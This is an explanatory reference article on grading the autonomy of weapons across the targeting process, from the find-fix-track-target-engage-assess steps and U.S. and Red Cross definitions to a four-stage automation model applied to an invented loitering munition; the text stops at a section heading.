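# Grading the autonomy of weapons stage by stage across the targeting process

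## How weapons find and attack targets, and what a level of automation is

A weapon's autonomy is its capacity to do some of the work of an attack without a person directing that work. Armed forces have used partly autonomous weapons since the Second World War, when the first homing torpedoes steered themselves toward the noise of a ship's propellers. Today a warship's radar can rank incoming missiles by how soon they will hit, and image-recognition software can mark vehicles in drone video. A weapon that does one of these jobs unaided may need a person for all the others. Even so, officials and engineers often describe a whole weapon with a single word, such as "semi-autonomous", or a single number on a scale. In 2000 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens and the engineer Thomas Sheridan proposed a finer method for automated systems in general, which separately grades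 how far a system automates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Whether this method suits weapons depends on what happens in an attack and on who or what does each part.

### One attack, step by step

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes targeting as selecting and prioritizing targets and matching a response to each. For a target that appears at short notice, American forces follow six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess (F2T2EA). Soldiers also call this sequence the kill chain. The names of the first four steps come from an October 1996 speech in which General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on Earth. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage,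 Assess* (2000), the remark became an unofficial slogan, and "engage" and "assess" were later added.

Suppose a truck carrying anti-aircraft missiles drives out of a shed while a surveillance drone is overhead. In the find step, an analyst watching the video may notice the truck first, or detection software may draw a box around it. At this point it is only a possible target. In the fix step, the unit establishes what the object is and exactly where it is. The analyst compares the truck with reference pictures and may ask for a second sensor, while a computer matches any radar signal from the truck against a library of known signals and works out coordinates. In the track step, the unit follows the truck as it moves. Software usually keeps the camera pointed at it, and the operator takes over when the truck passes under trees or pulls up beside a similar one.

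The fourth step, target, shares its name with the whole process. In this step, people decide whether to attack and with what. Staff check the truck against the rules of engagement and the list of protected sites, estimate the harm to anyone nearby, and pick an aircraft and a munition. Software can calculate the blast radius or suggest which weapon to use against the target. A commander with the required authority approves the strike. In the engage step, the pilot releases a missile, which then steers itself to the coordinates or homes in on the truck, although a person can abort some missiles in flight. Finally, analysts assess the result by comparing images from before and after the strike, and the commander considers whether to strike again.

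The whole chain can run quickly even with people at every step. Benitez (2017), in *It's About Time*, recalls a strike of 7 April 2003 in Baghdad. At about 2 p.m. somebody supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a residential neighborhood, at 2:48 commanders re-routed a B-1 bomber, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater at the target. So some 48 of the 60 minutes went by before the bomber turned, which helps to explain why armed forces want to automate the early steps as well as the missile. (Hussein survived. American troops captured him that December.)

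### Days, minutes and seconds

Most of the work on a planned target, which the U.S. Air Force calls deliberate targeting, happens long before any aircraft takes off. Staff start from the commander's objectives, study how the enemy's forces and infrastructure fit together, and nominate targets whose loss would matter. Intelligence agencies vet the evidence for each nomination. Staff then validate the target, which includes asking whether attacking it would comply with the law of war, and place it on a target list, a restricted list or a no-strike list. The joint commander approves a ranked list, and planners turn it into an air tasking order, which usually covers 24 hours of flying and takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare. About five such orders are in progress at a time, at stages from early strategy to assessment.

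Dynamic targeting, which follows the F2T2EA steps, handles targets that emerge too late for the current order. According to the Air Force, the steps are essentially the same as in deliberate targeting, and only the timing changes. Dynamic targets can be fixed as well as moving. For example, staff may watch an ordinary building for days, but it becomes a target only when a particular person or piece of equipment arrives.

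Missile defense allows even less time. A missile that flies at 300 meters a second, a little under the speed of sound, and first shows up on radar 15 kilometers away will arrive in 50 seconds. That is too little time to convene a staff, so people do most of the fourth step in advance by deciding what sort of radar track the defenses may treat as hostile and then switching the system to an automatic mode. The main American policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), normally requires three senior officials to approve such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as the targets are equipment and not people.

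A long gap between the human decision and the explosion does not by itself mean that more of the targeting decision was automated. In a planned strike, the gap may last days even though a person chose the specific bridge to hit. A missile-defense crew may switch on its system only a minute before the system fires, without knowing then which missile, if any, it will fire at.

### What people settle before activation

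Activation is the last human act before a weapon can attack without further human input. For the missile-defense crew, it is the change to automatic mode. For a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until its sensor picks up a target, it may be the launch. The Department of Defense's main definitions depend on the word "activated", but the directive's glossary does not define it, so the exact moment of activation is open to argument for a weapon that people launch first and arm later.

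People keep some control over a weapon after activation because their earlier choices still limit what it can do. Suppose two crews use the same model of radar-homing loitering munition, with identical software. One crew launches it for 20 minutes over a 5-by-5-kilometer patch of desert where only enemy radars operate. The other launches it for six hours over a 50-by-50-kilometer region that contains a civilian airport. If stray signals resembling the target switched on at the same rate everywhere, the second munition would encounter 1,800 times as many of them, because it covers 100 times the area for 18 times as long.

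The crews also choose the weapon's target profile, the set of sensed characteristics that cause it to treat an object as a target. "Any transmitter in this frequency band" is a very loose profile, while the signal pattern of one model of military radar is a tight one. A tight profile protects the airport even when the crews choose the area badly, at least if the sensor can tell the airport's signal from the military radar's.

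American policy treats these limits as part of the weapon's design. The Department of Defense requires systems to complete engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's and operator's intentions. A system that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. If the intended environment or set of targets later differs substantially from what the senior officials approved, the weapon needs a new review, even if its code has not changed.

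### Which weapons count as autonomous

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets ...". The definition includes operator-supervised weapons, which let a person stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The person's chance to intervene may still come after the first shot.

The department's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends mainly on the word "select", which means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. A particular formation of tanks is a specific group, but "tanks of this model" is not. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only the targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may still find, track and identify possible targets by itself, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot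 and steer the missile in the last part of its flight.

Homing missiles that lock on to a target only after launch can also qualify as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. The label therefore depends partly on how people use the missile, so an inspector could not determine it from the hardware alone.

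The directive's wording has been fairly stable so far. Paul Scharre, who led the working group behind the original 2012 directive, describes the 2023 text in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) as its first major update. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the new definition drops the word "human" before "operator". The change probably means little, because the glossary defines an operator as a person. A larger revision may be coming or already in force, because in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to issue an updated directive. The definitions given here are those of 2023.

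The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has long helped develop the law of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. It calls these two tasks the weapon's critical functions. Its 2021 position adds that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the attack. This definition and the Pentagon's agree on most cases, but the Red Cross has said that "select" includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking targets, which the Pentagon treats as separate from selection. They also differ on mines, which the American directive excludes and the Red Cross has described as a rudimentary kind of autonomous weapon. A United Nations expert group in Geneva was working on its own definition in 2026.

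### Software that only advises

Much of the recent automation in targeting is in decision-support systems rather than in weapons. A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends targeting decisions but does not itself apply force. It might search drone footage for vehicles, combine reports from several sensors or draw up a ranked list of targets for an officer to approve.

A Bloomberg report of June 2026, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes how the American armed forces revised their joint targeting doctrine that April without releasing it to the public. The revised doctrine foresees AI that checks whether data from several platforms agree, and it warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike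 targets". If that is accurate, the software is advisory, but the statement is the department's description of its own systems, not an independent test.

The Department of Defense's directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. On a plain reading, it covers a program that ranks targets if the program is part of a missile battery, but not if it runs on a computer at headquarters, even though the ranking may be the same and an officer may rely on it just as heavily.

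### The ten-point scale

A level of automation is a grade for how much of a job a machine does, from fully manual to fully automatic. The best-known scale has ten points and comes from a 1978 study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. At point 1, the person does everything without help. Four of the higher points show how the machine's role grows. The air defense examples are invented, since Sheridan and Verplank did not have weapons in mind.

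| Point | What the computer does | The same point in an air-defense unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | Lists every aircraft in range; the officer picks one or none |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Recommends one aircraft; the officer may ignore the advice |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in a limited time | Announces that it will fire in ten seconds; the officer can cancel |
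| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Picks an aircraft and fires, with no way for the officer to intervene |

An officer's inaction prevents an attack at point 4 but permits one at point 6. Bloomberg's account of the new targeting doctrine, as carried by NDTV, suggests the same shift. In that account, the doctrine describes present systems as ones in which "a human initiates actions" and looks ahead to systems in which AI initiates them while people monitor.

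The scale is informative about who makes the final decision, but much less so about the work that leads up to it. Two more invented systems illustrate this. In one, a program at headquarters searches drone video, detects and identifies vehicles, and recommends a single vehicle as the target. An officer agrees, and a gun crew aims and fires an unguided shell. In the other, a soldier finds an enemy tank through binoculars, recognizes the model and types in its position. A computer recommends one launcher and one moment to fire, the soldier agrees, and the crew launches a missile that steers itself to the tank.

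Both computers suggest one option and leave the choice to a person, so both are at point 4. But in the first system machines found and identified the targets and people fired, while in the second the roles were nearly reversed. If the first system labels a bus as a troop carrier, the image-recognition software may be at fault. The second system has no such software, and an engineer looking for its weak points would start with the missile's seeker. An engineer who knew only that both systems were at point 4 could not tell which component to test in each.

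## How the four-stage model grades automation

Sheridan and Verplank drew up the ten-point scale in 1978, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) extended it to the work that comes before and after a decision. Their paper, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, kept the ten points for decisions and added three other kinds of work that a machine can take over. They wrote it for engineers who have to decide how much of a job to automate, and took most of their examples from aviation.

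The four stages come from psychology. A person takes in sights and sounds, works out what they mean, chooses a response and carries it out. A machine can do some or all of the corresponding work, which the model divides into information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. Each stage gets its own grade, but only decision selection has numbered points. The other stages have descriptions of what more automation looks like, and whoever grades a machine has to judge how far along the range it falls.

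### Information acquisition and analysis

Information acquisition covers sensing and registering data. At a low grade, the machine only moves a sensor. Civil air traffic radars, for instance, sweep the sky in a fixed pattern, while a military radar may lock on to something it has detected. At a moderate grade, the machine also organizes the incoming data, for example by listing aircraft in the order a controller should handle them or highlighting the label of an aircraft that may have a problem. Filtering is more complex, because the machine selects certain items and brings them to the operator's attention.

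Parasuraman and colleagues separate highlighting from filtering because highlighting leaves the raw data visible and filtering may not. Suppose a drone's camera shows 40 vehicles in a town, and software picks out three that look like missile launchers but misses a fourth. If the software draws boxes on the full picture, the operator can still notice the fourth launcher, although the boxes will probably pull attention toward the other three. If it sends only cropped images of those three, the operator cannot correct the omission and has no sign of it. False alarms are easier to catch, because in both cases the operator can see that a vehicle the software picked out is actually a bus and reject it.

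A system can filter data and still let the operator see the raw version. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) describes a concept for supervising uncrewed naval surveillance boats in which software filters and prioritizes detections, but the operator can call up detailed data and "unfiltered but highlighted views". This access helps only if the operator has time to use it, and someone supervising several boats during an attack may not.

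Information analysis means drawing inferences from data. At a low grade, a machine extrapolates, as when a cockpit display shows the projected path of a nearby aircraft. At a higher grade, it combines several variables into one value or picture. The authors' example is a display aid for airports where two runways converge. It projects one aircraft's approach path onto another's, so the controller doesn't have to imagine the overlay to see whether the two will come too close. Still more complex programs summarize data to suit the user's situation. In an air-defense unit, analysis would include combining a radar track's speed, height and heading to infer that the object is a missile and predict where it will land.

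### Where analysis ends and decision begins

Decision selection means choosing among possible actions, and the ten-point scale applies to this stage. The authors place the ground-proximity warning system in airliners at point 4, because it recommends one maneuver and the pilot can ignore it. A system then being considered for combat aircraft would take control and avoid the ground if the pilot did not. They place it at point 7, where the computer acts and then informs the person.

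Inferring what an object is can sound much like deciding what to do with it. Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish the two on the grounds that a machine that selects a decision, unlike one that only analyzes, necessarily relies on explicit or implicit assumptions about how good or bad the possible outcomes would be.

A calculation shows how analysis differs from recommending a decision. Suppose software estimates that a radar track has a 90 percent chance of being an incoming missile and a 10 percent chance of being an airliner. That is analysis, and engineers could check it by counting how often such tracks turn out to be missiles. Recommending whether to fire also requires values for the harm from letting a missile through, M, and the harm from shooting down an airliner, A. If firing always destroys the object, holding fire has an expected harm of 0.9 × M and firing has an expected harm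 of 0.1 × A. Firing is better only if M is more than one-ninth of A. A crew defending an empty warehouse and a crew defending a full ship could accept the same 90 percent estimate and reasonably make opposite choices. If a program recommends "fire" to both crews, its designers have chosen a ratio of M to A for them, perhaps without writing it down.

The line is harder to apply to ranked lists. The 2000 article gives a list of aircraft in order of priority as an example of information acquisition, but Parasuraman's later work for the U.S. Army treats a prioritized list of possible attacks as a low grade of decision selection. Any ranking by priority rests on some view of what matters most, even if the first list ranks information and the second ranks actions. Detection software also depends on such a view, because the threshold at which it reports an object sets a trade-off between misses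 and false alarms. Anyone grading a program that ranks targets therefore needs to ask what the ranking is based on. Sorting tracks by "importance" requires a judgment about the value of an attack, unlike sorting them by distance.

### Carrying out the choice

Action implementation means carrying out the choice, and when this stage is automated, a machine replaces a person's hand or voice. The grade depends on how much of the work remains manual. Photocopier users can sort the pages themselves or have the machine sort, collate and staple them. An air traffic controller who has decided to pass an aircraft to the next sector can complete the transfer with a single key press.

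A person can press a key to start an action that is otherwise highly automated. Similarly, a missile that steers itself to a target has a high grade for action implementation even if a soldier chose the target and pulled the trigger. The soldier's choice of target affects the grade for decision selection.

Parasuraman and colleagues admit that their four stages grossly simplify human cognition. In most tasks the stages overlap in time and depend on one another, and people often act in order to perceive, as when they turn their heads to see something better. They defend the model as useful for design and do not claim that the mind works in four steps. The stages overlap in machines too. A radar that locks on to one aircraft is acquiring information, but that aircraft has already been chosen, and tracking it may leave the radar collecting less information about the rest of the sky.

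### How designers arrive at a grade

The article is meant to help designers choose grades, and it sets out a procedure for doing so. Designers pick a stage, propose a grade for it and ask how that grade would affect the people who work with the machine. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious its errors would be. If the answers are bad, they change the grade and repeat the assessment. They do the same for the other stages. Effects on people come first because automation changes what the operator has to do and can create new work.

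In the earlier example of an air-defense program at point 6, which fires unless the crew cancels in time, the designers would first consider mental workload. The program would relieve the crew during a raid, when there are more tracks than people can assess. But automation can also add work at the worst time, as when a late runway change forces pilots to reprogram the flight computer during the last minutes of descent.

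Automation can also reduce situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on. People notice changes less readily when somebody or something else makes them, so a crew that only watches the program choose may lose track of which aircraft are where. If the program is nearly always right and the crew has other tasks, people may also become complacent, stop checking the data behind its choices and miss the occasion when it is wrong. The last human effect is skill loss, since a crew that has not picked a target unaided for a year will be worse at it. These effects matter most when the program fails, because the crew then has to take over with a poor grasp of where the aircraft are and weaker skills.

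The designers would then turn to reliability and the cost of error. Parasuraman and colleagues define risk as the cost of an error multiplied by its probability. By that definition, an error that kills 200 people once in 10,000 engagements carries the same risk as one that kills two people once in 100. The harm an error does depends on where the crew uses the program, so the same software could pass at a remote desert base and fail near an airport.

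If point 6 fails, the designers might try point 4. A grade that passes is an upper bound, so the designers have a reason not to go higher but are free to go lower. The model has no formula for weighing benefits against risks, such as a lighter workload against more complacency, so two competent teams could choose different grades for the same machine.

Wickens later questioned how closely automation's harm to human performance depends on its grade. In his part of *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (2013), by Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, he describes the conventional view that a greater "degree of automation", meaning a higher level or a later stage, improves routine performance but leaves people worse at coping with failures. He calls this view elegant and perhaps too simple. In a 2010 analysis, he and four colleagues had found that more automation did not necessarily make people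 respond worse when it failed. Wickens suggests that clear displays and training for the unexpected may protect people. If he is right, designers whose air-defense program fails at point 6 could instead keep the grade and improve the display, though they would then have to show that the new display works.

### What the authors recommend for high-risk decisions

Parasuraman and colleagues accept high automation of information acquisition and analysis if it is reliable enough. They are more cautious about decisions. If the risk is low, a machine can make the decision and act on it. If the risk is high, the right level of automation depends largely on whether a person must step in when the machine fails.

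Full automation, at point 10, could be justified if nobody will have to take over from the machine. The paper gives the example of elevators, where no operator stands by to take over the choice of floors. A high grade can also be justified when people are too slow. If instruments detect certain serious faults in a nuclear reactor, control rods drop into the core without waiting for an operator. Missile defense also leaves people little time, but a false alarm at a reactor shuts it down and loses some electricity, while a false alarm in missile defense can mean firing at an airliner and killing everyone on board.

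The authors want decision selection kept at a moderate grade if a person is expected to take over after a failure, because a higher grade erodes the awareness and skills that person would need. They put the burden of proof on designers who want to go higher. In their example of a future air traffic control system, they set the limit for risky decisions at point 4.

If designers automate a high-risk decision further anyway, the authors advise them to leave some of the action implementation to a person. A controller who has to carry out the machine's choice by hand has one more chance to review it before it takes effect. How much protection this gives depends on what the controller can see and how long they have to look, so a soldier who is shown a flashing button and has two seconds to respond is unlikely to review the choice.

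### The model in army command and control

In 2007 Parasuraman and two researchers from the U.S. Army Research Laboratory applied the model to soldiers who supervise robotic vehicles. In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007), they recommend a very high grade, if necessary, for information acquisition and analysis, but a moderate one for decision selection unless its reliability is close to perfect, which they think is rarely possible.

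Their explanation depends on the difference between analysis and decision. A soldier with an information aid still has to judge how good each course of action is, which gives some protection against bad data. A decision aid makes that judgment for its user, who may then stop thinking of alternatives. They support this with experiments in which wrong recommendations harmed people's targeting choices more than flawed information did. They also say that information aids do not hide the raw data. That is true of highlighting, but filtering sometimes does hide data, according to the 2000 article itself. Their case for very high grades at the early stages is therefore weaker for software that discards most of what the sensors collect.

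The authors also grade a real weapon, Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), an American system that intercepts ballistic missiles. They describe it as having relatively high automation of information acquisition, information analysis and decision selection, but low automation of action implementation, because a person controls the execution. This profile fits the advice to add a manual step after a highly automated decision. But the only source they cite for their description is a page on a defense-industry website.

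The low grade for action is also questionable. A THAAD interceptor steers itself after launch, which is a great deal of automated action by the standard of the controller's key press. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo seem to be grading who gives permission to fire, whereas the 2000 definition is about how much of the work a person does. Either could be useful to know, but a reader who sees "low" needs to know which one was graded.

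The four stages are sometimes grouped into two, with "information automation" covering acquisition and analysis and "decision automation" covering selection and implementation. This grouping would hide a contrast in the THAAD missile defense system, where the level of automation is high for selection but low for implementation.

### Grades that change during use

So far each stage has had one fixed grade. With adaptive automation, the grade changes while people are using the system. In an example from the 2007 article, an aircraft's defenses switch to automatic only when an enemy begins a certain kind of attack. Besides a critical event like this, the trigger can be a drop in the operator's performance, signs of strain in their heart or brain activity, or a model's prediction that they will be overloaded. Designers can also combine these triggers.

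Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report an experiment in which people supervised a simulated drone and a ground robot. Participants identified targets seen by the drone, rerouted the robot around obstacles and answered radio messages. They also had to notice when icons changed on a map, which the researchers used to measure situation awareness. In one condition participants did everything themselves, and in another software identified the targets for them. In the third, adaptive condition, the software took over that task only if a participant had noticed fewer than half of the map changes. Participants noticed the most changes in the adaptive condition and the fewest in the manual one. They also reported a lighter workload in both automated conditions than in the manual one.

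The software in this experiment identified targets, which is information analysis, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of switching decision selection on and off. *Teaming with Technology*, Johnson's meta-analysis of studies from 2000 to 2025, offers broader support for adaptive automation. It found consistently lower workload and moderate gains in performance and safety in settings relevant to industry.

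Operators may not know what the machine is about to do. Letting them switch the automation on themselves, an arrangement called adaptable automation, makes it more predictable but gives them one more thing to do. Measuring a drop in an operator's performance can take from tens of seconds to many minutes, which is too slow for many battles. Heart and brain signals are faster, but as of 2007 nobody had shown that the sensors worked reliably in rugged field conditions.

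Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend starting with adaptive systems that leave decision authority with the operator. They accept either a system that asks permission to switch on the automation or one that announces it will switch on the automation unless the operator overrides it. These designs are points 5 and 6 of the ten-point scale when the scale is applied to the change of mode. In the second design, a distracted operator permits the change by doing nothing. For crew protection, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo would also allow specific safety or tactical responses without permission.

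The same ambiguity appears in the recent naval concept. Van Tuijn and colleagues gave different grades to observing, orienting, deciding and acting, after two naval experts had found no single grade best for all four. Two other experts reviewed the mixed version and favored it, which is encouraging but weak evidence. Routine maneuvers can run automatically, while escalatory actions require "human-approved execution", defined as execution after explicit approval or after a visible countdown runs out. An escalatory action could therefore go ahead without approval while the operator was attending to another boat.

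## How to turn targeting steps into a stage profile

A stage profile is a set of four grades, one for the degree of automation at each stage of a weapon's targeting work. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) similarly argue that a machine's autonomy can differ between observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and that a fuller ranking should reflect this. But Parasuraman and colleagues gave numbered points only for decisions and did not say how to divide up an attack. Anyone profiling a weapon has to settle some questions first, starting with which equipment and people count as "the weapon".

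### Choosing the unit

"Weapon" can mean a missile, a missile with its launcher and crew, or everything from the first sensor to the explosion. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) include the munition, the launching platform, the sensor, the targeting process and any communications links. NATO's glossary, quoted in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026), also includes personnel.

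The choice of where to draw the system's boundary changes the grades. A missile on its own contains no people, so every task it performs is fully automatic by definition, while a wide enough system always includes a person. Williams and Scharre, in *Autonomous Systems*, a 2015 volume for NATO, list nested systems that run from a microchip through an airplane and its crew to a whole national defense system. They note that a Predator drone has nobody aboard but needs a large ground crew, so the aircraft is unmanned and the system is manned. In their account, a "level of autonomy" describes how much control has moved from one part of a system to another, for example from a ground station to an aircraft. The level therefore means little until someone specifies where the system ends.

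A sensible unit for assessing human control is the munition, its launcher and everyone who can still stop the attack. An engineer who wants to know what the onboard software does may prefer to assess the munition alone. If a program at headquarters picks out the objects to attack, the unit needs to include the whole targeting chain, because the launcher's crew may never see the evidence for those choices.

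A stage that the unit does not perform should have no grade, rather than the lowest one. A laser-guided bomb steers toward a spot of laser light but does not choose a target. Grading it "manual" for decisions would wrongly imply that the unit includes a person who chooses the target.

### Before and after activation

People make some of the choices in an attack before activating the weapon, which may make others afterward. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) found in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that people set a loitering munition's limits in advance and that it can then find and attack an individual target by itself. A grader who merges the two periods will give decision selection an intermediate grade that is wrong for both.

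Separate stage profiles for the periods before and after activation are better than a single one. The area, the time limit and the target profile do not change the grades. For example, a munition that attacks without human approval is as automated over a desert as over a city. These details therefore belong in a note beside the second stage profile.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, went further in 2012 and recommended dropping levels of autonomy. As Williams and Scharre recount, the board had found that a system could be at more than one level at once. It also thought that levels drew too much attention to the computer and too little to how it works with its operators. The board wanted designers to state which mental tasks go to people and which to computers, and to let that split vary by mission phase and level of command. Separate profiles for each unit and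 period answer part of this criticism, but they do not show whether the people and the computer work together well.

### Sorting six steps into four stages

The F2T2EA steps describe an attack in the order a military unit carries it out. Most steps involve more than one of the four stages, which describe kinds of work.

| Step | Main stage | Work in the same step that belongs elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
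| Find | Information acquisition | Labeling an object as a possible target is analysis |
| Fix | Information analysis | Collecting data with another sensor is acquisition |
| Track | Acquisition and analysis equally | None |
| Target | Decision selection | Estimating harm to bystanders is analysis |
| Engage | Action implementation | Picking one of several objects in a missile's view is decision selection |
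| Assess | Acquisition and analysis, in a new cycle | Choosing whether to strike again is decision selection |

Even "find" covers several tasks. Lundgren and Wood note that a system might gather data, assess it, flag people or objects as hostile, or combine these tasks. They also consider it much less fraught for software to track a target that a person has identified than to find a target for a person to track. A grader who knew only that one of the six steps was automatic could not tell which of these the software did.

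Of the targeting steps, tracking fits the stages worst. To follow a truck in drone video, software predicts where the truck will be in the next frame, searches that part of the picture, identifies which shape is the truck and turns the camera to keep it in view. Turning the camera is acquisition, while prediction and matching are analysis, and a matching mistake can send a missile to the wrong truck. The software repeats this many times a second, but a person can take over part of it, for example by steering the camera while the software keeps a marker on the truck. A grader should therefore find out whether a person or the software keeps the sensor on the object, and which of them judges that it is still the same object.

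Much of the work in the target step doesn't involve choosing. If an officer names a bomb and a program calculates its blast radius, the program is doing analysis, but if the program recommends which bomb to use, it is doing decision selection.

The four-stage model has no separate stage for assessment. After a strike, analysts collect new images and infer the damage from them. Collecting the images counts as acquisition for the next decision, and inferring the damage counts as analysis. This second cycle may have different grades from the first.

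Because of these overlaps, individual tasks are easier to grade than whole steps. Scharre and Horowitz list the tasks involved in an engagement, and each fits one stage except tracking, which has to appear under two. Acquiring a target and cueing it (pointing it out to a person or another sensor) are information acquisition, and identifying it is analysis. Prioritizing targets, selecting one and timing the shot are decision selection. Aiming, homing and detonation are action implementation.

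### Four grades for each stage

The grades in the next table are this reference's proposal, not a published standard. Nobody has tested whether two graders using them would agree. The grades are letters because people might be tempted to add up numbers.

| Grade | Information acquisition | Information analysis | Decision selection | Action implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | People point the sensors and search all the data | People work out what an object is and what it will do | People choose the target and the moment without suggestions from a machine | People carry out every step by hand |
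| B | A machine points the sensors, or sorts or highlights the data, and people still see all of it | A machine calculates partial results, such as a projected path, and people identify the object | A machine suggests options, and nothing happens until a person picks or approves one | A machine carries out some steps and people do the rest |
| C | A machine filters the data, and people can retrieve what it left out in time to use it | A machine identifies the object, and people can check the evidence and correct the result in time | A machine chooses, and a person can cancel before the weapon commits to the target | A machine carries out every step, and a person can abort |
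| D | A machine filters the data, and people cannot retrieve the rest in time | A machine identifies the object, and people cannot check and correct the result in time | A machine chooses, and nobody can cancel | A machine carries out every step, and nobody can abort |

An observer at a realistic trial could establish most of these facts by watching what people do and what their screens show. The line between B and C for decisions depends on what happens if the person does nothing. A label such as "in the loop", which usually means that a machine waits for a person, is less reliable. Van Tuijn and colleagues apply it to a level that would be C here, because the software goes ahead with its own proposal if the operator has not picked a task in time.

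Stopping an attack counts under decision selection if it happens before the weapon commits to a target (for instance, by starting its final dive) and under action implementation if it happens later. When a stage contains several tasks, the grader should record the highest grade among the tasks that could change what the weapon hits, and name the task that earned it. Otherwise, the low grade for pointing an antenna by hand could hide the fact that software discards most of the signals. If people load, aim and fire a gun, its unguided shell gets an A for action because no machine steers it, even though nobody can call it back.

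The grades apply to the weapon as its designers meant it to work. Lundgren and Wood include the words "if properly functioning" in their definition of an autonomous weapon so that a broken one still falls under the rules, and a malfunction likewise doesn't change a weapon's profile. The grades also describe what people can do, which may differ from what they do. A crew with ten seconds to cancel gets a C for decision selection even if nobody on it has ever cancelled. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agree with him that models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

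### Why the ten-point scale does not work for sensing

The decision column compresses the ten-point scale into four letters. Point 1 is A, points 2 to 5 are B, point 6 is C and points 7 to 10 are D. The top four points differ in what the machine reports to people after it has acted. That difference matters less when the action is a missile launch.

The same ten points would make little sense for information acquisition. They describe options, approvals and vetoes, but a radar can pick up thousands of echoes in one sweep, and nobody can approve each of them. A crew also cannot veto the loss of data it never sees. The scale does not distinguish between highlighting data and filtering it out.

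Williams and Scharre report that NASA researchers Proud, Hart and Mrozinski (2003) instead wrote new descriptions for each stage, with eight levels each for observing, orienting, deciding and acting. At level 4 of observing, the computer displays all the information and highlights what is relevant. At level 5 it displays only filtered information, and at level 8 none. At level 4 of acting, the computer gives a person a fixed time to veto before it goes ahead. These descriptions don't show that highlighting data and firing unless somebody objects are equally automated, even though both are level 4. The letters in the table above have the same weakness, so a grader can compare C with D for sensing, but not C for sensing with C for decisions.

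### A worked example

The Plover is an invented loitering munition that homes on radar transmissions. An invented coastal brigade launches it from a truck and also flies a surveillance drone.

The attack begins with the drone, which flies along the coast on a route its operator has set. Its receiver picks up every radar signal in range, but its software sends the command post only those that resemble military radar signals. The others stay on the drone until it lands, so information acquisition gets a D. At the command post, a program compares each signal with a library and proposes a radar model. An analyst can look at the signal and change the answer, so analysis gets a C. An officer then decides, without advice from a computer, to attack radars of one model inside a 10-by-10-kilometer area during the next 30 minutes. Decision selection therefore gets an A. Action also gets an A because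 the launcher's crew aims the launcher by hand, types in the limits and presses the launch button. No further human input is necessary, so the launch is also the activation.

In flight, the Plover scans for signals and reports only those that match its target profile. The crew cannot see the rest, so acquisition gets a D. If several radars match, the software picks the one with the strongest signal. It then sends the crew the radar's model and position, but not the signal itself, and waits 15 seconds for them to cancel. If nobody does, the Plover dives. Decision selection therefore gets a C. The radio link closes when the dive begins, and the Plover steers itself to the radar. The crew cannot abort the dive, so action gets a D.

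Analysis after launch gets a D because the crew cannot examine the signal behind the identification. This stage is the hardest to grade. The crew might still notice that the reported position is in a fishing harbor and cancel, and a lenient grader could give that a C.

| Unit and period | Acquisition | Analysis | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munition alone, after activation | D | D | D | D |
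| Munition, launcher and crew, before activation | none | none | none | A |
| Munition, launcher and crew, after activation | D | D | C | D |
| Whole chain, before activation | D | C | A | A |
| Whole chain, after activation | D | D | C | D |

The last row repeats the third because nobody at the command post can watch or stop the Plover in flight. If an analyst there could see the raw signal and had time to call the crew, the whole chain would get a C for analysis, but the crew's row would stay the same.

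An officer approved an attack on a radar of a certain model, and the software picked which one. The brigade could truthfully say that an officer approved the attack, but the profile records the two choices separately, with an A before launch and a C after it. Under the Pentagon's definition, the Plover is an autonomous weapon system even though the crew can cancel the attack.

The C grade also depends on the radio link. If an enemy jams it, no cancellation can arrive and the Plover dives after 15 seconds. The decision grade for that flight is effectively D, even though the software hasn't changed. A designer could prevent this by making the Plover abandon the attack when it loses contact, but then an enemy could defeat it with a jammer. The profile should specify which behavior the designer chose.

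After the strike, the drone keeps its camera on the site and sends back the full video, which rates a B for acquisition. The analyst judges the damage unaided and the officer decides whether to launch again, so analysis and decision both get an A. This makes the brigade's second cycle much less automated than its first.

### Why the grades should not be averaged

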